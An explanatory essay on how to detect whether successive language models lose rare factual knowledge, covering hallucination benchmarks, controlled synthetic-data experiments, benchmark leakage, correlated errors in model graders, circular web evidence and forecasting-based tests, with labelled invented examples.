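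The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also gave more right answers, so this doesn't look like knowledge collapse. It left far fewer questions unanswered, and the extra answers raised its accuracy by 12 points and its hallucination rate by 17. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, but said more research was needed to explain the results. The changes on SimpleQA were much smaller, with accuracy rising from 47% to 49% and the hallucination rate from 44% to 51%.

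The o4-mini model gave fewer right answers than o1 and three times as many false ones, but it is smaller, and OpenAI expected it to know less. Comparing models of different sizes gives little evidence of how models change between generations.

The totals also can't show whether o3 lost particular facts. It could have lost hundreds of rare ones and gained a larger number of common ones. Checking this would require the results for each question. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

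Newer system cards use a different test. OpenAI takes conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error and has the new model answer them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that it made more claims per response, so its responses contained an error only 3% less often.

An invented example shows how the two figures can differ so much. If a model makes 10 claims per answer and each has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 65% of its answers contain an error:

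$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

If a later model makes 12 claims, each with an 8% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is $1 - 0.92^{12} \approx 0.63$. The error rate per claim has fallen by a fifth, but a reader is almost as likely as before to find an error in the answer. Testers would therefore describe the change very differently depending on whether they tracked only claims or only answers.

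In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors on such conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the error that the user had reported. This is encouraging evidence of progress on known mistakes. But OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had made mistakes in them, so the test can detect many gains ($c$ in McNemar's test) but very few losses ($b$). A fact that older models always got right and a new one gets wrong would rarely appear in it.

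AA-Omniscience avoids that bias because its questions don't come from users' complaints. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 points. That rate covers only questions that a model doesn't get right, and GPT-6 Astra had fewer of those, so the number of wrong answers must have fallen by more than two-fifths.

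The best accuracy on those questions also rose over time. Artificial Analysis at one point ranked Gemini 3 Pro Preview first with 56%, and later ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 67%.

These results are good evidence against a broad loss of knowledge in leading models. They are much weaker evidence about the rarest facts, because none of the published figures are broken down by how often the facts appear in human-written text. As the dilution example shows, a drop on only a tenth of the questions can easily go unnoticed in the total score, especially when scores on the rest are rising quickly.

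### Finding the cause

Suppose a tester finds the warning sign in a commercial model. Accuracy on rare facts has fallen and stays low even when the model is required to guess, while accuracy on common facts and fluency haven't changed. Synthetic training data could have caused this, but so could many other things that developers change at the same time.

For example, a developer might make the later model smaller, and smaller models generally recall fewer facts. It might filter the training text differently. OpenAI filters training data partly to reduce personal information, and a stricter filter could remove text about obscure people like Helvig even if no synthetic text were added. The developer might also train the model for longer on mathematics and code, or serve it in compressed form. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, with no new training text.

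The amount of synthetic data may rise along with these changes. If each release's training data contains more synthetic text and is more heavily filtered, even a perfect correlation between synthetic text and lost facts would not show which of the two caused the loss.

A controlled experiment could. The researcher would start several series of models from the same original model and change only the text:

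| Series | Training text in each generation | What the series helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The original human-written text | The effect of repeated training itself |
| Synthetic | Text written by the previous model | The effect of replacing human text |
| Mixed | Half original text, half from the previous model | Whether keeping human text prevents the loss |
| Restored | Synthetic text, with the missing facts added back | Whether the loss comes from facts missing from the text |

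Every series would need the same amount of text, the same number of training steps and the same settings. The synthetic text should also cover the same subjects as the human text. Otherwise a series might lose facts about engineers just because its text was mostly about cookery.

The most informative comparison is between the human and synthetic series at the same generation, rather than between a model and its predecessor. If both series lose 5 points on rare facts, repeated training is the more likely cause. If the human series loses 1 point and the synthetic series loses 6, replacing human text with synthetic text accounts for about 5 points of the loss.

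Invented facts, which Le used, make the experiment cleaner because the researcher knows exactly how rare each fact is and no model could have learned it elsewhere. The researcher could add 500 such facts to the original text once each, another 500 ten times each and another 500 a hundred times each, then train the original model on the result.

Before training each new model, the researcher can also search the generated text for every fact. Helvig's date might appear correctly, appear as 1962, or be missing. If later models mostly fail on the missing dates, sampling loss is the likely mechanism. If they mostly repeat false dates from the text, they have learned an earlier model's wrong guesses. The restored series tests the first explanation directly, since putting the missing dates back should also restore accuracy if sampling loss is the cause.

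The researcher has to repeat each series with different random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and compare the runs. McNemar's test can show that two particular models differ on facts of this kind, but these random choices can make even two models trained on the same text differ. If all five synthetic runs recalled fewer rare facts than all five human runs, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%. With three runs of each, it would be 1 in 20, which only just reaches the 5% level.

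Le used parts of this design, as did Nakamura and colleagues. Small open models make the full experiment affordable, but a model with a billion parameters may lose rare facts more easily than one many times larger. Only the companies that train the largest models could repeat the experiment at full scale. They could more cheaply train two copies of a mid-sized model on their real mixture of text, one with the synthetic part and one with human text in its place, and test both on the panel.

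## Keeping the answer key and the graders independent

A panel can show a decline only if the questions, the answer key and the grader stay reliable while the models change. But newer models may have trained on the questions, graders are often models that learned the same mistakes, and models may have written some of the web pages that testers use as evidence. Any of these problems can make a later model look better than it is.

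### Leaked questions

Suppose someone posts the whole panel online, with answers, and a later model trains on that page. When the model answers that Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1958, it has learned the date. But the tester chose the panel's 500 rare facts to represent millions of others, and the model learned only those 500 from the page.

If a share $\ell$ of the questions leaks and the model gets all of those right, its measured accuracy is

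$$\ell + (1 - \ell)\,a,$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on facts that did not leak. If $a$ falls from 40% to 30% between two models, a leak of one question in seven is enough to keep the measured score at 40%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found much larger leaks. It gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them continue writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the options and correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if all of it matched, including the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. But no model reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA, so a leak in one test is weak evidence of a leak in another.

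The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions:

| Base model | Original average | No credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The first model drops to last place, but this correction is harsh. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, mostly because 85.4% of the questions now count as wrong. It answered about 97% of the remaining 14.6% correctly. It may have memorised those questions without reciting them, or it may be good at such questions. The corrected score shows how much of the original score depends on leaked questions, but only new questions could show what the model would have scored without the leak.

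Leaks can also be accidental and hard to notice. The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, meant to train it on rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). Their software selected files labelled "train". The science benchmark GPQA has no practice questions, and its test questions carry that label on a popular dataset-sharing site, so rephrased test questions ended up in the training text. An audit found the same problem with TruthfulQA.

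During training, the model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4, and the rise looked no different from its progress on other tests. Outsiders found the leak by inspecting the training data, which they could do only because the developers had published it.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by what it takes to stop them. The examples here are invented:

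| What reaches the model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question, in any wording | The panel's question about Helvig's first bridge | Keep the questions private |
| The document behind the question | Helvig's obituary | Control the sources, or write questions that combine several |
| The outcome of an event that the model should predict | The winner of a bridge design contest | Ask about undecided events |
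| Many questions of the same type | Thousands of quiz questions about first bridges | Change the details and test again |
| The answer, during the test | A page that the model finds with a search tool | Block access and read the logs |

Keeping the questions private stops only the leak in the top row. The obituary isn't a problem for a memory test, because a model that learned 1958 from it has the knowledge the test measures. Angulo and colleagues likewise count prior access as contamination only if it lets a model score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

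Two outside coders also examined 41 documents, including model releases and evaluation papers, and none of the documents addressed all five kinds of leak. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the finer breakdowns are less reliable.

### Private and renewed questions

If a test has both public and private questions, a leak of the public ones should raise scores only on those questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the two sets when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. The correlation was 0.991, and scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public set than on the private one, so there is little sign of leakage.

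The average gap is more important than the correlation, which would have been just as high if every model had gained ten points on the public questions. The correlation does help rule out a large gain by a single model. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 leaves a typical scatter of about 3 points around the trend, so a 20-point gain from a leak would stand out but a 2-point gain would not.

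The comparison would also miss a leak of both sets. To test a closed model, a tester has to send the private questions to the company's servers and trust the company not to train on them.

A fully private test also prevents outsiders from judging the quality of its questions. One compromise is to publish a sample. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) released about 20% of the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple tasks, and kept the rest private.

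Testers can also regularly write new questions about facts old enough for every model in the series to have learned them. The older models have to answer the new questions too, because if those questions are easier, they could hide a decline. This works only while the older models remain available, which favours open models, since anyone can keep a copy.

### Questions written by models

Writing thousands of new questions by hand is expensive, so some testers have a model write them from authoritative sources, as Jackson and colleagues did for AA-Omniscience. People review and validate the questions, and the system is supposed to drop or rewrite any that depend on knowing the source document. For instance, it removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation.

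Giving the writing model a source makes it less dependent on its own memory. The model can still misread the source, or silently replace a date with one it learned elsewhere, as Llama 4 Scout did when a supplied list misdated a battle. It can also copy errors from the source, such as the newspaper's 1985.

Filtering for difficulty can then concentrate these errors. Suppose a system writes 10,000 questions, of which 200 have a wrong answer in the key. The tester removes every question for which a group of leading models gives the answer in the key. If the models correctly answer 60% of the 9,800 sound questions, 3,920 of those remain. But the models' answers will rarely match a wrong key, so nearly all of the 200 faulty questions remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 5%.

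People should check the key's answers to the hardest questions first, especially where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Agreement among models is only a reason to recheck the key, because models can share a mistake.

### Graders that share a model's mistakes

If models made unrelated mistakes, a second model would be a good check on the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They took each pair of models and looked only at questions that both got wrong:

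| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

We should expect some agreement above chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. Choosing a strong grader from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee independence.

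Voting among models is also less reliable when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This raised the scores of models weaker than the grader, which accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, because the grader sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

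An invented example shows how this could hide a decline. A grader with no answer key knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions, and accepts any answer that matches its own. Two models are right only on questions that the grader also gets right, but the later model has learned more of the grader's mistakes:

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong answers that match the grader's | 12 | 18 |
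| Answers that the grader accepts | 72 | 73 |

Accuracy falls by 5 points, but the measured score rises by 1. This could happen if both the grader and the later model had trained on the same earlier model's outputs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this bias in graders that had no answer key. They first measured how similar two models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

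$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 70% of the time should agree on about 52%. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is $(0.70 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52)$, or about 0.38. (The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options.)

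Nine graders then judged free-text answers to difficult questions. The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the grader averaged 0.84, partly because better models are more similar to a good grader. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

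These models are now old, but a similar pattern appears in newer ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with specialised classifiers at grading essays, dialogues and other texts. When one of these classifiers was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors. Most of these labels record people's ratings of quality, so this is weaker evidence about how models judge facts.

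A grader with an answer key should be much safer because it only has to compare two answers, but it may ignore the key when the key contradicts what it has learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the key with a wrong one and asked a range of models to grade by the new key. Their reliability dropped sharply, and common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the supplied key but was factually wrong.

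A grader that ignores a deliberately false key may also ignore a correct one. If it has learned the false date 1985 for Helvig's bridge, for example, it could reject 1958 even when the key lists 1958. Testers can check for this by swapping some answers in the key and seeing whether the grader follows it. For dates and numbers, they can often avoid the problem by using a simple program to compare the answers.

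When only a model can do the grading, people should check a sample of its verdicts. Let $q$ be the share of answers that the grader accepts, $s$ the share of right answers that it accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong ones. The true accuracy is then

$$a = \frac{q - w}{s - w}.$$

In the example of the two models, the grader accepts all the right answers, so $s$ is 1. It also accepts 12 of the earlier model's 40 wrong answers (30%) and 18 of the later model's 45 (40%). For the later model, the formula gives $(0.73 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40)$, or 55%, which is the true accuracy. If the tester reused the 30% measured on the earlier model, the result would be 61%, and the later model would falsely appear to be better than the earlier one. The human check therefore has to include answers from every model, as Kim and colleagues also recommend.

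### When an error becomes its own evidence

Checking claims against the web avoids relying on a grader's memory, but the web may contain the same errors. Suppose a website publishes a model's biography of Helvig that includes a guessed date, 1962, and two other sites copy it. A later model may learn the date as a fact and repeat it. A claim-checking program that searches the web will then find three pages that agree and label the date "supported", even though all three took it from the first model's guess.

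The number of pages is misleading because they all come from one source. If three independent sources each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%. If two of them had instead copied the third, that chance would be 10%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, simulated a small web of this kind. They started with 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, three models from different companies read a random half of the posts and each added a sentence about Bitcoin's prospects to the collection. After 60 rounds, about 90% of the posts came from models. A measure of the distance between the three models' answers had fallen from over 20 to around 5, and their sentences had almost the same meaning.

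The models converged without being retrained, so reading one another's outputs can be enough to make models agree. However, the simulation added no new human posts, and the topic was a matter of opinion, so it can't show whether false facts would spread this way. Some of the convergence may also be due to sample size, because each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and larger random samples resemble one another more.

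A tester comparing model generations can save the evidence once and use the same copy for every model. Otherwise, new web pages could change the scores even if the models stayed the same. An archive from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, should contain far less model-written text than today's web. But it will lack newer facts and still contain human mistakes, such as the newspaper's misprint.

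Primary records are better where they exist. Helvig's own papers or the town's register of bridges could settle a date that three biographies with no stated source could not. Tracing every claim to such a record would take too long, so people can trace a random sample of the claims that the program labelled "supported". If they check 300 and find none that rest on circular evidence, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the claims labelled "supported" do.

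### Screening the training text

Developers could also try to find model-written text before they train on it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for this that needs no information about which model wrote the text. It uses three statistics:

- **Variety of words.** Model-written text may repeat a smaller vocabulary.
- **Rare phrases.** The score tracks how quickly the frequency of short word sequences falls from the commonest to the rarest. A steeper fall suggests that rare phrases are missing.
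- **Disagreement between models.** Three small language models measure how predictable each document is. Their results tend to differ less on model-written text than on human text.

The program compares these three numbers with their usual values in text known to be human-written. With $f$ for the new text's values, $\mu$ for the averages in human text and $\Sigma$ for the matrix that records how the values vary together, the score is the Mahalanobis distance

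$$s = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)}.$$

If the statistics were unrelated, a text 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the human averages would score $\sqrt{4 + 1 + 4} = 3$. The matrix adjusts for overlap, so two statistics that usually move together don't count as two separate warnings.

In a small trial, the combined score ranked collections of text by their share of artificial material with a correlation of 0.93. Word variety alone did better, at 0.97, but the artificial text was easy to detect because it consisted of repetitive sentences the researchers had written themselves. The combined score may be more useful for fluent model-written text, though the trial doesn't establish this.

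Myakala and colleagues also tested whether contamination harmed factual recall. They mixed documents containing eight invented facts with other text, so that 70% of the collection was artificial, and fine-tuned a small model on it. The model recalled all eight facts when the artificial text was handwritten and seven when another model had written it. Removing the most suspicious 60% of the text did not change these results. Removing 75% reduced recall to six and five facts, respectively, because the program began deleting documents containing the facts.

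This result doesn't show that contamination is harmless. The collection was so small that the model saw each fact many times during training, and the researchers attribute the lack of any loss to this flaw. Each fact also remained in the text, whereas the main danger in recursive training is that rare facts disappear.

Screening for model-written text doesn't test whether the text is true. A filter could discard an accurate model-written biography of Helvig and keep the newspaper article that misprinted her date. It could reduce the amount of model-written text in a training set, but someone would still have to check the facts.

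### Facts that nobody has written down yet

A model can't have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. A tester can ask it for the probability that a planned bridge will open before June, record the forecast, and later use the actual outcome as the answer key.

Recording the forecast before the event also stops a model with a search tool from looking up the result. Testers sometimes save time by asking about events that happened after the model's training cutoff but before the test. They then have to trust the stated cutoff and keep later pages out of the search results.

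A common measure for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the bridge opens on time and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasting differs from factual recall because the future is uncertain even to someone who knows all the available facts. When a well-calibrated model gives events a 70% chance, about 30% of them don't happen, so those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.21 even though the misses aren't hallucinations. The year of Helvig's first bridge, by contrast, is already settled, and a model has either learned it or not.

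A good forecast also relies heavily on common patterns, such as how often construction projects finish late. A model could lose thousands of rare facts and still forecast well, so a steady score would not rule out knowledge collapse. A better score would not necessarily mean better judgement either. If two models forecast the same event without a search tool, the one with the later training cutoff has more recent news to work from.

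Testers can use measurements that haven't been made yet to check whether a model recognises what it can't know. Suppose engineers will survey a bridge next month and publish its length to the nearest millimetre for the first time. A model that confidently gives a figure that precise today is guessing. A range would be a better answer, and over many such questions the tester can check whether ranges given with 90% confidence contain the measured value about nine times out of ten.

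Newly opened archives can provide independent evidence for answers already in the key. If a library releases Helvig's letters next year and they date her first bridge to 1958, as the key does, the tester has support for that answer from a document that was neither written by a model nor used to train one. If the letters also mention an unknown second bridge, a question about it can't measure recall, because no model could have learned about it.
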